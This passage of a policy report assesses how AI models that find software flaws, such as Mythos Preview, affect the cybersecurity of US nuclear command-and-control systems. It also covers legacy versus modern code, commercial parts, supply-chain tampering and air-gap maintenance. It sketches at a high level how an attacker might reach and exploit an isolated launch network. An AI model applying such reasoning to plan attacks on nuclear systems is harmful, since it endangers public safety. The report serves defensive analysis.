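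University researchers soon found similar abilities in other models. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI system that looks for flaws in compiled Windows programs. In a test on 20 components with 64 known vulnerable functions, the system found all 64. Two commercial coding agents without the system's special tools found 61 and 49, and the best conventional analysis program found at most 35. The system also found 39 zero-days, for which the researchers received $203,000 in rewards.

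A launch network might have logic flaws, which are harder to recognize than memory flaws. A logic flaw is a gap between what the code does and what its designers intended, such as a path around a password check. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe involve misuse of the computer's memory, which automatic tools can confirm reliably. Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, but the researchers had no equally reliable way to confirm them. An attacker who wanted a launch network to accept a false order would have to use the code itself to work out the secret rules for accepting orders.

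### Defenses that slow and defenses that block

To use a flaw, an attacker must be able to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and could trigger many of them over a network. But after several thousand scans it had not produced a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that gave full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it.

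*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports a conference talk in which Carlini described several "remotely exploitable" Linux flaws that he had found with an AI coding tool. Finding them was a considerable achievement, but readers of such accounts can easily miss that calling a flaw exploitable is different from having an exploit that defeats every protection on a real machine.

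Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that work through friction from those that create hard barriers. Friction deters people by making an attack tedious, but a company or government can run thousands of copies of a model through the tedious steps. A hard barrier blocks the step itself. Their examples of hard barriers are loading the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory and preventing the computer from executing data that an attacker has written to memory.

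A barrier in software can still fail if the attacker has a second flaw. In one of the Linux exploits, the kernel's location was unpredictable, but Mythos Preview used another flaw to find it. A manual safety switch on a missile is a harder barrier.

An undocumented program on an unfamiliar processor may take years to understand, but its obscurity only delays an attacker who keeps studying it. Software from the 1970s also predates the practice of loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes bugs harder to exploit. An attacker who managed to reach such software might therefore face fewer barriers than on an up-to-date Linux machine.

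Even good barriers may not protect the "always" half of the always/never rule, because many of them crash a program to stop an attacker from taking it over. On a launch network, a crash at the wrong moment could be the attacker's goal. The OpenBSD flaw would be very serious there, even though it gave no control over the machine.

### How much later models add

The size of the advance in 2026 depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

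Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so many people were searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked networking program, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

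The curl result suggests that a new model might find little in old launch code if the Air Force had already searched it thoroughly with earlier models. It also suggests that an attacker would not need the newest model if the Air Force had not done that search. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives told the government in June that Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security checks.

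### Reaching the system

An attacker without a copy of the code can sometimes find flaws by sending inputs to a running system and watching the responses. OpenAI tests its models this way on 34 web applications, giving them no source code or description of the flaw. But this method requires access to the target and many attempts, and an outsider has neither with a nuclear network.

AI models have become good at moving through networks they can already enter. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it. However, Quinn reported on the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine from its tests whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

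To reach an isolated network, an attacker's exploit would still have to cross the air gap, as Stuxnet did. AI might help by searching stolen maintenance records for a forgotten link to the outside. If there is no such link, crossing the gap remains the largest obstacle after getting the code.

### Trusting an exploit nobody has tried

Exploits often depend on small details of the target. Carlini and colleagues warn that two of the Linux exploits they published would probably stop working if somebody rebuilt the same kernel with different settings. An exploit developed against last year's copy of a launch program may therefore fail on this year's version.

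The usual remedy is to test on a working copy. When Lee and colleagues gave their AI system a live Windows machine and debugging tools, it produced a confirmed crash in 67.5 percent of cases. The commercial agents did not have those tools and produced none, even though they had found most of the flaws. *Veritas* (2026) likewise concludes that an AI system analyzing machine code is more reliable if it can check its claims by running the program.

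Old or specialized software can be difficult to run without the original hardware. In the firmware experiment by He and colleagues, which paired AI models with software flaws, only 8 of 150 pairings led to a successful attack on the real software. In 45.3 percent of all runs, the agent built a simulation of the vulnerable device and attacked that. An exploit tested only on such a simulation might fail on the real system, and the attacker might not find out until trying to use it. The models in that study were not the strongest available, and newer ones would probably do better.

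Some agents did get the real firmware running. In six of the 16 successful runs, the firmware was for the same type of processor as the researchers' computer, so the agent did not have to imitate a different one. In four others, GLM-5.2 wrote substitutes for missing parts of the device. A 1970s computer is much simpler than a modern device, so it should be easier to imitate if the attacker has its manuals. The radios, encryption equipment and special terminals attached to it would be harder to imitate.

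Checking a vulnerability sometimes requires the equipment itself. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes tests in which an agent studying real firmware asked the researchers to buy devices so that it could check the vulnerabilities it had found. A spy agency could buy a commercial radio for this purpose, but it could not easily buy a launch center's encryption unit.

This uncertainty matters more to some attackers than to others. Suppose an exploit has a 60 percent chance of disabling a launch center, and the attacker must disable all five centers that share control of a group of missiles. If small differences between the centers make the outcomes independent, the chance of disabling all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If the centers are identical, it could be as high as 60 percent. A government planning a surprise attack would be reckless to rely on either figure, especially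 since an aircraft could still launch the missiles. But a government that only wanted to cause confusion could accept a much lower chance of success.

Early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 said in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that experts still had to direct the models and check their results. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, argued in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that nobody yet knew how the models' abilities would carry over to real operations. This offers some reassurance about criminals, but less about a nuclear-armed state, which already employs such experts and can now give each of them much more help.

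### The test on classified systems

The public evidence closest to NC3 comes from an exercise in which American intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on June 11, 2026, that the model "broke into" nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command.

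Later that month, an unnamed U.S. official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

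The accounts conflict less than they appear to. The official said that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them within hours, but did not say that the model failed to break in. Warner was repeating what somebody else had told him, and "broke into" is a natural way for a politician to summarize a technical briefing. Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist spread the quotation, later wrote that it should not be read literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

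Neither account names the systems or indicates whether any belonged to NC3. Many classified networks run ordinary commercial software on ordinary computers, and that software is well covered in models' training data. It is also unclear how much the testers gave the model at the start. If they supplied the code or an account on the network, they provided what AI does least to help an attacker obtain. The exercise is good evidence that classification does not keep flaws out of software, but it reveals very little about a foreign attacker's chances against an isolated 1970s message network.

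No public study has tested a model on NC3 code, because that code is not public, so outsiders do not know how many flaws it contains or how quickly a model would find them. The government could find out, since it has the code, the surviving manuals and working equipment for testing an exploit. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks. Neither the NSA nor the Air Force has said publicly whether anyone has used such a model on the launch network.

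## Whether larger modern software is weaker or stronger

Defenders of the old equipment assume that a small program is more secure because it has few mistakes, while modernizers assume that a large one can be more secure if it is better built. Most of the available evidence comes from aircraft, phones and commercial operating systems.

### Millions of lines

Each of the launch network's floppy disks could hold about 27,000 instructions, while a modern combat aircraft needs millions of lines of code. The F-35, which is due to take over carrying American nuclear bombs in Europe, is well documented, but even its published counts range from 8 million to 24 million lines. Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* gives the lowest of the four counts. Two others come from the same GAO official, Michael Sullivan, as reported by Gizmodo and Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the fourth comes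 from a Lockheed Martin executive.

| Aircraft | Lines of code | Reported by | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 Super Hornet | 1.5 million | Gizmodo | Apparently on-board code |
| F-22 | 5 million | Gizmodo | Apparently on-board code |
| F-22 | About 8 million | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Undefined; inferred from "roughly three times as much" for the F-35 |
| F-35 | At least 8 million | Lin | Undefined |
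| F-35 | Nearly 10 million | Gizmodo | On-board code |
| F-35 | 19 million | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Undefined; an early company estimate |
| F-35 | 24 million | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Undefined |

The two largest counts probably include software on the ground, such as the system that manages the F-35's repairs. One line in a modern language can become several machine instructions, so line counts understate the difference in software size between the floppy disk and the fighter.

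GAO's July 2026 assessment reports that the Sentinel missile program had finished about 18 percent of its coding, but it does not give the total size of the software. The amount written had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to working out what the software must do. More of the code than planned will need nuclear certification, a special approval for software that could affect a nuclear weapon. According to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design in February, so they could still make the software smaller. Lin expects the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine to depend on computers much as the F-35 does, for everything from navigation to fire control.

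### What a flaw count leaves out

Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of code. A program of 100,000 lines then has 10 flaws, and a program of 10 million lines has 1,000. To have only 10 flaws, the larger program would need a rate 100 times lower, or one flaw per million lines.

An attacker may need only one flaw. If the attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent in the small program and nearly 100 percent in the large one. Better AI narrows that gap by raising the chance of finding each flaw. If that chance rises to 20 percent, the chance of finding at least one in the small program rises to 89 percent.

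Small size gives the defender a more lasting advantage, because the defender has to find every flaw. With a 99 percent chance of finding each one, a defender would find them all about 90 percent of the time in the small program, but only about 1 time in 23,000 in the large one.

But these figures assume that an attacker can reach every flaw and that all flaws are equally useful, which is wrong for any real system. Suppose only 20,000 lines of the large program handle raw messages from outside, and the rest of the program receives only what those lines have approved. At the same flaw rate, an outsider can directly reach 2 flaws. If 60,000 lines of the small program handle raw messages, an outsider can directly reach 6. The large program is then harder to attack, as long as the separation holds. This is difficult to ensure because an approved message can still trigger a flaw deeper inside,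 but it is easier when messages are short and rigid, as launch orders are.

Flaws also differ in what they let an attacker do, which a flaw count doesn't measure. Software in weapons does jobs as different as aiming a missile and maintaining a pilot's oxygen, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Lin points out that a small unauthorized change could make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar. A flaw in a repair schedule might keep a bomber on the ground for a day, while one in the code that checks launch orders could break either half of the always/never rule.

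The number of flaws still matters, partly because attackers combine them. Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on the security of Google's Android phone software, writes in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) that when flaws are common, attackers can chain several together to get past defenses that would have stopped any one of them. Suppose an attack must break through three layers. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that all three do is 73 percent. If better programming lowers the chance to 10 percent per layer, the chance that all three do falls to 0.1 percent.

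### Complexity and better tools

Lin argues that every function added to a system brings more interfaces, options and interactions that designers can get wrong and evaluators have to check. This case against large systems doesn't depend on any particular flaw rate. Lin cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

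He also thinks people usually put function ahead of security when the two conflict. Protective measures make a system awkward to use, so people turn them off or work around them to get their work done. Lin would accept extra complexity for some purposes, such as sensors that stop a warhead from exploding until it has been through the physical conditions of a real delivery.

In other weapons, the added functions can be very useful. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a 2016 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares analog and digital versions of the SA-3 air-defense missile. The advertised chance of destroying a target is 50 percent with the analog version and 72 to 99 percent with the digital one, which can also counter jamming automatically. However, the digital version is open to network attack, and its operators, who need less training, may lose the ability to notice when someone is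 deceiving it. A similar trade-off applies much more to warning systems than to the launch-order channel.

Lin allows that better programming tools can, at least for a while, let engineers add functions without making a program harder to understand, and the best answer to him starts from this exception. His example is the compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Memory-safe languages are a newer advance of the same kind. They stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch, which is the kind of mistake behind most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues described.

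Google now writes much of Android in one of these languages, Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, and he estimates the figure for Rust at 0.2. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if that code contains four more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. People have had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

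A thousandfold improvement is far more than the hundredfold one that the large program needed in the example, but it applies only to memory-safety flaws, which have typically made up about 70 percent of the total across the industry. Without them, the program of 10 million lines would still have 300 of its 1,000 flaws, 30 times as many as the small program. Other kinds of flaw can make a memory-safe program accept a launch order that it should reject, and in 2025 they made up more than 80 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

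Rust also has gaps. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language normally forbids, so Google keeps other defenses. In the near miss, Android's memory manager would have turned silent corruption into a crash, which is good on a phone but possibly bad in a launch center.

The same tools work on small programs. The 100,000-line program in the example would have 3 flaws instead of 10 if it were written in Rust. Memory-safe languages are therefore a good reason not to keep the launch network's old assembly code, which has no such protection, but a weaker reason to reject Lin's view that the new system should do less.

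### Whether code improves with age

People have had time to find the mistakes in old code, an advantage that no programming language can give a new program. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested how much this helps in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and 15 versions. They distinguished original flaws from those introduced later. Reports of the original flaws became less frequent over time, so the old code was getting safer, but slowly. Half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and original flaws made up 62 percent of all vulnerabilities reported during the study.

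Ozment and Schechter could count only the flaws that somebody had found. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview discovered in 2026 must have been in the code for most of the years they studied.

Google engineers made a similar argument in 2024. They calculated from the typical lifetimes of vulnerabilities that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer of them per line than new code. If the number per line fell by even a factor of 3.4 every five years, a 40-year-old program would have about 18,000 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than a new one, and old launch software would have almost none.

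But the number of flaws in old code falls only when people find and fix them. Google's figures come from widely used programs that many people search, attack and repair. Launch software behind an air gap gets much less of that attention, because the isolation that keeps out attackers also keeps out most of the people who would look for flaws and help fix them. Its maintainers fix the faults that operators notice, and Lin reasonably counts decades of such repairs as an advantage of the legacy system. However, a flaw triggered only by a carefully malformed message may never have appeared in routine use. Rewriting the software starts the process of finding and fixing flaws again, as it did for the missile crews' screens.

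New software also has some protection for a time because people are unfamiliar with it. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei, Matt Blaze and Jonathan Smith measured the time between a program's release and the disclosure of its first vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon. Its length depended mainly on how familiar people were with the program, and much less on the quality of the code. Code reused from earlier products was a major source of the vulnerabilities found.

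That seems to contradict Lin, who writes that systems are most vulnerable when new because users haven't yet found and fixed the problems. Both can be true, because a new system may have the most flaws when attackers know the fewest of them. AI models that can make sense of unfamiliar code in hours will probably shorten that honeymoon, and a launch system built on familiar commercial software may hardly have one.

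### Tests on real weapons

Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers attacked weapons that were still in development, and software size seems to have had little to do with some of the worst results. In its 2018 audit, GAO attributed the testers' success partly to poor password management and unencrypted communications, which small programs can have too. Officials who ran the weapons programs told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

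GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon hadn't tested every program and the tests didn't cover the full range of threats. Lin adds that reviewers sometimes could not examine a company's proprietary software. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's conclusion that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without enough thought for cybersecurity.

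Those tests are now old, and GAO cautioned that programs may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. The audit is also little help in comparing new software with old, because it mainly covered weapons in development.

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) described more frequent testing but found that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. The requirements it added later were vague and demanded little of contractors. Security specialists Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler write that three of the five programs GAO reviewed had no such requirements in their contracts at signing. They argue in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* that military software is unlikely to be more secure than commercial software, since military systems contain many of the same chips and much of the same code.

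In its July 2026 assessment, GAO reported that fewer major programs than a year earlier were completing cybersecurity assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Among programs on a faster track for prototypes, only 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving on, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Most programs had no zero-trust strategy. The programs reported these figures themselves, and the figures describe schedules, so they don't show whether today's weapons would withstand an attack better than those of a decade ago.

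Late testing makes repairs harder because a program has less time and money left for them. Separate programs are developing new engines and a new radar for the B-52, which carries nuclear weapons, and each plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has begun. Sentinel had no approved cybersecurity strategy. Its managers intended to update the strategy as part of getting approval to return to full development, which they aimed to do in December 2026.

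## Whether commercial parts and suppliers can be trusted

Weapons share chips and code with civilian products because the military has chosen to buy hardware and software on the general market instead of having it made to order. It calls these products **commercial off-the-shelf (COTS)**.

### Why nuclear programs buy them

Commercial parts are cheap mainly because many customers share the cost of designing them. If a chip costs $50 million to design, that adds $1 to the cost of each chip when 50 million phones use it, but $10,000 when the only buyer is a missile program that needs 5,000. When the Navy began extending the life of its Trident submarine missile in 2002, it used as many commercial parts as possible to hold down costs and improve the missile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Draper to provide interferometric fiber optic gyros (IFOGs)*. Commercial parts also save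 time, since somebody has already designed them and built the factory.

Sometimes the military has little choice, because its dedicated suppliers are disappearing. Wolfe (2026), the vice admiral in charge of the Navy's Trident missile program, told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that building more of the current missiles was impractical, partly because some of their parts are obsolete. Wolfe also said the industry that makes radiation-hardened electronics had aged and shrunk to single suppliers. These companies rely on small teams with unusual skills and receive orders irregularly.

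Commercial parts can't solve that problem, because few ordinary customers need a chip that keeps working near a nuclear explosion. But commercial products can replace many other parts, such as the computers inside a submarine's hull.

### Commercial equipment on Trident submarines

The Navy has described this replacement openly. In *Nuclear Forces*, Benedict (2016), Wolfe's predecessor, told the Senate that the Navy was modernizing Trident's shipboard systems with commercial hardware and software. He said the last of the 14 American missile submarines received the first round of upgrades in April 2014. All four British missile submarines and both countries' land-based facilities had also received that round, and four installations of later rounds were complete.

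The shipboard systems include navigation, which gives the missile its starting position, and fire control, which prepares it for launch and gives it targeting data. A Navy notice in SAM Daily (2021), a listing of government contracts, covered navigation hardware and software for later rounds of the same program and for the Columbia class. For fire control, the Navy awarded General Dynamics a contract with an initial value of $255 million to support the Ohio class and equip the Columbia class, according to Seapower's *General Dynamics Mission Systems Awarded Contract to Continue Support*.

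Benedict's testimony shows that commercial equipment has been part of the most survivable American nuclear force for more than a decade, so the Navy's remaining choice is how to manage it. The testimony doesn't establish how exposed the submarines are, because Benedict did not name the commercial products or say how much of each system they made up.

Warheads have moved in the same direction more slowly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes them, told auditors that because current warheads are old, they contain little information technology at risk. Warheads entering service after 2030 may contain more, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023).

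### The five-dollar capacitor

The best-documented problem with a commercial part in an American nuclear weapon involved reliability, not an attack. The parts were capacitors, which store electric charge, in the B61-12 bomb and the upgrade of the W88, a warhead for Trident missiles. Charles Verdon, who ran NNSA's weapons programs, explained the problem at a September 2019 hearing, which the House Armed Services Committee published as *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (2020).

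The capacitors passed tests on their own, in larger assemblies and in flights of the complete weapon. But a warhead has to stay reliable for 20 to 30 years after production, which is too long to wait for a test result, so engineers stressed the capacitors beyond their planned use. A few failed to meet the requirements. In June 2019 a panel of outside specialists advised NNSA to replace the capacitors and accept the delay.

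| | Figure given in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Original capacitor | About $5 |
| Replacement capacitor | About $75 |
| Delay to first production | About 18 to 20 months |
| Added cost, B61-12 | $600 million to $700 million |
| Added cost, W88 | $120 million to $150 million |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Bomb Programs Face Delays, Cost Hikes* (2019) gives nearly the same costs, with a W88 range that starts at $125 million. These were early estimates, and Verdon hoped to cover the costs by simplifying other warheads instead of asking Congress for more money. NNSA told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2022 that both weapons had reached first production.

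At the low end, the two programs' added costs came to $720 million, enough to cover the $70 price difference on about 10 million capacitors. But NNSA could not have bought the better, $75 version at the start because the standard for it did not yet exist.

Verdon blamed the way NNSA brought commercial parts into long-lived weapons, and above all its failure to appreciate how much production lots can differ. Suppose 1 lot in 20 is weak. A buyer who tests one lot has a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if ten more lots arrive, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one is weak. An ordinary customer can replace the few devices that fail, but NNSA would have to take warheads apart to replace the parts.

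The mistake mattered more than it would have during the Cold War, when about 30 percent of warhead components came from outside NNSA's own plants. By 2019 about 70 percent did. NNSA responded by testing parts earlier and more rigorously. Those tests would also catch some sabotage, but a competent saboteur would design a part to pass them.

### Altered parts and hijacked updates

Sabotage during manufacture is the hardest danger to assess. A counterfeit or sabotaged component could make a nuclear weapon malfunction, according to Energy Department documents cited in GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019). Malicious code in a component could also lie dormant until someone activated it, though GAO was describing both possibilities as risks rather than actual incidents.

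An attacker who alters a part must also get it into the right weapon. Buying commercial parts offers some protection, because workers at a capacitor factory have no reason to know that one box among thousands is going into a bomb. A company that makes chips only for nuclear missiles is a much clearer target.

That anonymity depends on the paperwork staying private. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, an NNSA subcontractor, led to the public posting of invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects, according to The Record's *US nuclear security administration criticized by watchdog over cybersecurity failures*. Records like these could help an attacker work out which company supplies what.

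GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that three of NNSA's seven main contractors did not think their contracts obliged them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA required it. NNSA has since clarified the rule and carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations. Those changes improved rules and plans, but they don't show how well a small supplier would now resist an intruder.

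The government can also refuse to buy from a suspect company. In 2013 Congress gave the energy secretary the power to do this without telling the company why. By August 2019 nobody had used it. NNSA officials told GAO that approval could take six months or longer and that each exclusion applied to only one purchase, so the supplier kept its existing contracts and could compete for new ones. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §2786*, also allows bans of up to two years, which should help with the single-purchase limit.

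An attacker can take over the system that a software supplier uses to send out updates instead of targeting a factory. Russian intelligence did this to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion product helps organizations manage their networks. In 2020 about 18,000 customers installed updates containing the intruders' code, although the intruders went on to exploit only a small fraction of those customers. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so checking it would not have revealed the tampering. The Energy Department found the malicious software on its business networks and said it had not affected national security work, including NNSA's.

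The SolarWinds breach is good evidence that a trusted supplier can deliver an attack to careful customers. It is weaker evidence about launch systems, because the intruders relied on infected networks contacting them over the internet. An isolated network would have blocked that contact, but it would not necessarily have stopped code written to do damage without further instructions.

### One product, many targets

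The most common danger is an accidental flaw rather than tampering. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program does. Programmers had built it into thousands of products, and many organizations did not know whether they had it.

AI makes such flaws more dangerous to military buyers because it lowers the cost of searching for them, and anyone can study a commercial product. An attacker would have to steal the Air Force's launch-network code before examining it, but can buy a copy of a commercial operating system, have AI models search it for as long as the money lasts, and test an exploit on the same equipment that the military uses.

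The attacker can also spread the cost over many targets. If finding a flaw and writing an exploit costs $1 million, a component used in 50 systems brings the cost down to $20,000 per system, compared with the full $1 million for custom software used in only one. This excludes any work to adapt the exploit to each system. Even on Trident, the first round of commercial upgrades went to 18 submarines in two navies, so a flaw in that equipment could exist on all of them. The attacker would still need a way to reach a submarine at sea.

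Supporters of commercial software reply that popularity also attracts defenders. Thousands of researchers examine a widely used program, companies pay them for the flaws they report, and every customer benefits from the repairs. Only a few people may ever have read a piece of custom military code. Mythos Preview's search of curl, a heavily checked program, found just one minor flaw, which supports this argument. But the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows that public inspection can miss something serious for decades.

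Suppose a commercial program and a custom one each start with 100 exploitable flaws. Outside researchers help the commercial supplier remove 95, while the military's testers remove 50 from the custom program. An attacker who can examine a program has a 20 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, but has only a 10 percent chance of stealing the custom code. The chance of finding at least one flaw is then about 67 percent for the commercial program and 10 percent for the custom one, even though the custom program has ten times as many flaws left. An attacker who has already stolen the custom code is almost certain to find a flaw in it, which makes the custom program the more vulnerable of the two.

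These numbers are invented, but they show why counting repairs can't settle the argument. The owner of custom code may never learn that someone has stolen it. AI also weakens one argument for popular software. Much of that software's advantage came from the many people willing to examine it, and AI models can now do much of that work for the owner of a custom program.

### Trusted factories and parts lists

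One remedy is to control where chips come from. Since 2004 the Pentagon has paid for access to trusted foundries, chip factories whose staff and procedures it has vetted. This makes it harder to alter a chip during manufacture, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the chip's design or flaws in the software that runs on it. The arrangement also depends on who owns the factory. IBM ran the main trusted foundry until 2015, when it transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund.

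The government could make more parts itself. At the 2019 hearing, Representative Doug Lamborn asked whether NNSA should make all of its non-nuclear components in-house. Verdon said the agency would decide part by part and bring back those that vendors would struggle to make to its standards. NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes many of these components, was already short of floor space and workers.

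Deciding part by part makes sense for security too, although Verdon was talking about reliability. A chip that checks launch codes could be worth buying from a trusted foundry even at a very high price. A capacitor may need only better testing, and a cooling fan on a separate circuit may need neither.

A second remedy is a component inventory, which lists the parts or software inside each product. When researchers disclose a flaw like the one in Log4j, an agency with an accurate inventory can look up which systems contain the component instead of checking every system. The inventory can't reveal a flaw nobody has reported or a chip somebody has secretly altered. An inventory would also be valuable to a spy, so the agency has to protect it.

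In 2023, NNSA was a long way from having an inventory of the computer systems in its weapons and manufacturing equipment. It estimated that its sites might have hundreds of thousands of pieces of manufacturing equipment and industrial controls with embedded computers, and it had no estimate of the number of computer systems in or in contact with its weapons. Each site was assessing a single piece of equipment as a learning exercise. That September, NNSA adopted a strategy for protecting weapons' information technology.

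NNSA has done more to track suppliers. In 2020 it and its contractors set up an Electronic Parts Program to address long-term risks to the supply of components. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) describes at least 80 working groups and programs, commercial software that monitors suppliers for problems, and scorecards that one contractor shares with its vendors. Most of this is meant to prevent shortages. If only one company makes an essential part, a contractor may accept the risk. GAO also found that in its fiscal year 2025 plan, NNSA told Congress about seven of the eight risks its officials considered priorities, but gave ways to reduce only three and did not identify any of them as a priority.

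### Checking purchased code

Buyers can ask to read a supplier's source code before they install its product. Reading it can expose careless programming, but the supplier may refuse, and the source code may not match the program it delivers. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders' tool inserted their code only while the company's computers were turning source code into the finished product. A reviewer who read the stored source code would have seen nothing unusual. Buyers can check for this kind of tampering by building the program independently from the reviewed code and confirming that the result is identical to the supplier's.

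With AI, a buyer may no longer need the supplier's cooperation to search a finished product for flaws. The system that Lee and colleagues tested could find flaws in compiled Windows programs, but those flaws were accidental. A deliberate back door can look like an ordinary feature, such as a maintenance password, and a model that reads software can't detect a change in the physical chip.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a model flags 99 percent of malicious updates and 1 percent of harmless ones, and 1 update in 10,000 is malicious. Among 10,000 updates, it would probably catch the malicious one, but it would also flag about 100 harmless ones. Specialists would have to examine every flagged update. That workload might be reasonable for a launch system that receives a few updates a year, but not for every computer at a weapons plant.

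NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, plans to use AI for the simpler task of vetting vendors. He said in September that industry "has not done enough" on security (Wilkinson, 2026, *Nuclear agency's top IT official*). Vetting can identify a company with foreign owners or poor security practices, but it would probably have approved SolarWinds before the attack, since many federal agencies were already customers.

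An inspector that runs on a commercial AI model also depends on the model's supplier. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September a federal appeals court left in place the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label officials more typically give companies with suspected ties to adversaries (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The dispute began when Anthropic sought limits on military uses of its models, but the court's majority also accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence those models was a security risk.

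That concern applies to any model whose maker can change or withdraw it. An agency could avoid both problems by keeping a fixed copy on its own isolated computers, but it would still have to trust the company that trained the model, which for the downloadable Kimi K3 is a Chinese developer. Using two models from unrelated companies would make it harder for one supplier to hide a back door, and the agency could test both by planting known flaws in sample code and seeing which ones they miss.

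## Whether isolation survives maintenance, logistics and software updates

A flawless part from a trustworthy supplier can still be tampered with on its way from the factory to the weapon. A system with no network connection still receives new software, data, spare parts, test equipment and maintenance crews, and each one briefly connects the system to whatever it touched before. GAO wrote in 2018, in a passage Borja quotes, that "any exchange of information is a potential access point for an adversary."

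The risk from brief maintenance connections adds up. Suppose each visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing malicious code, and crews make ten visits a year to each of 400 missiles. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one infection during the year is about 33 percent. Real visits are not independent, because crews reuse the same laptops and load copies of the same program. An infection where technicians prepare the laptops and copies could therefore spread to many missiles, so those few places are worth guarding closely.

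In 2008, the Pentagon found a worm called agent.btz on secret and top-secret networks that were not connected to the internet. Officials thought an authorized user had probably plugged in an infected USB drive, which the rules prohibited. The Pentagon then banned USB drives on all its networks for more than a year.

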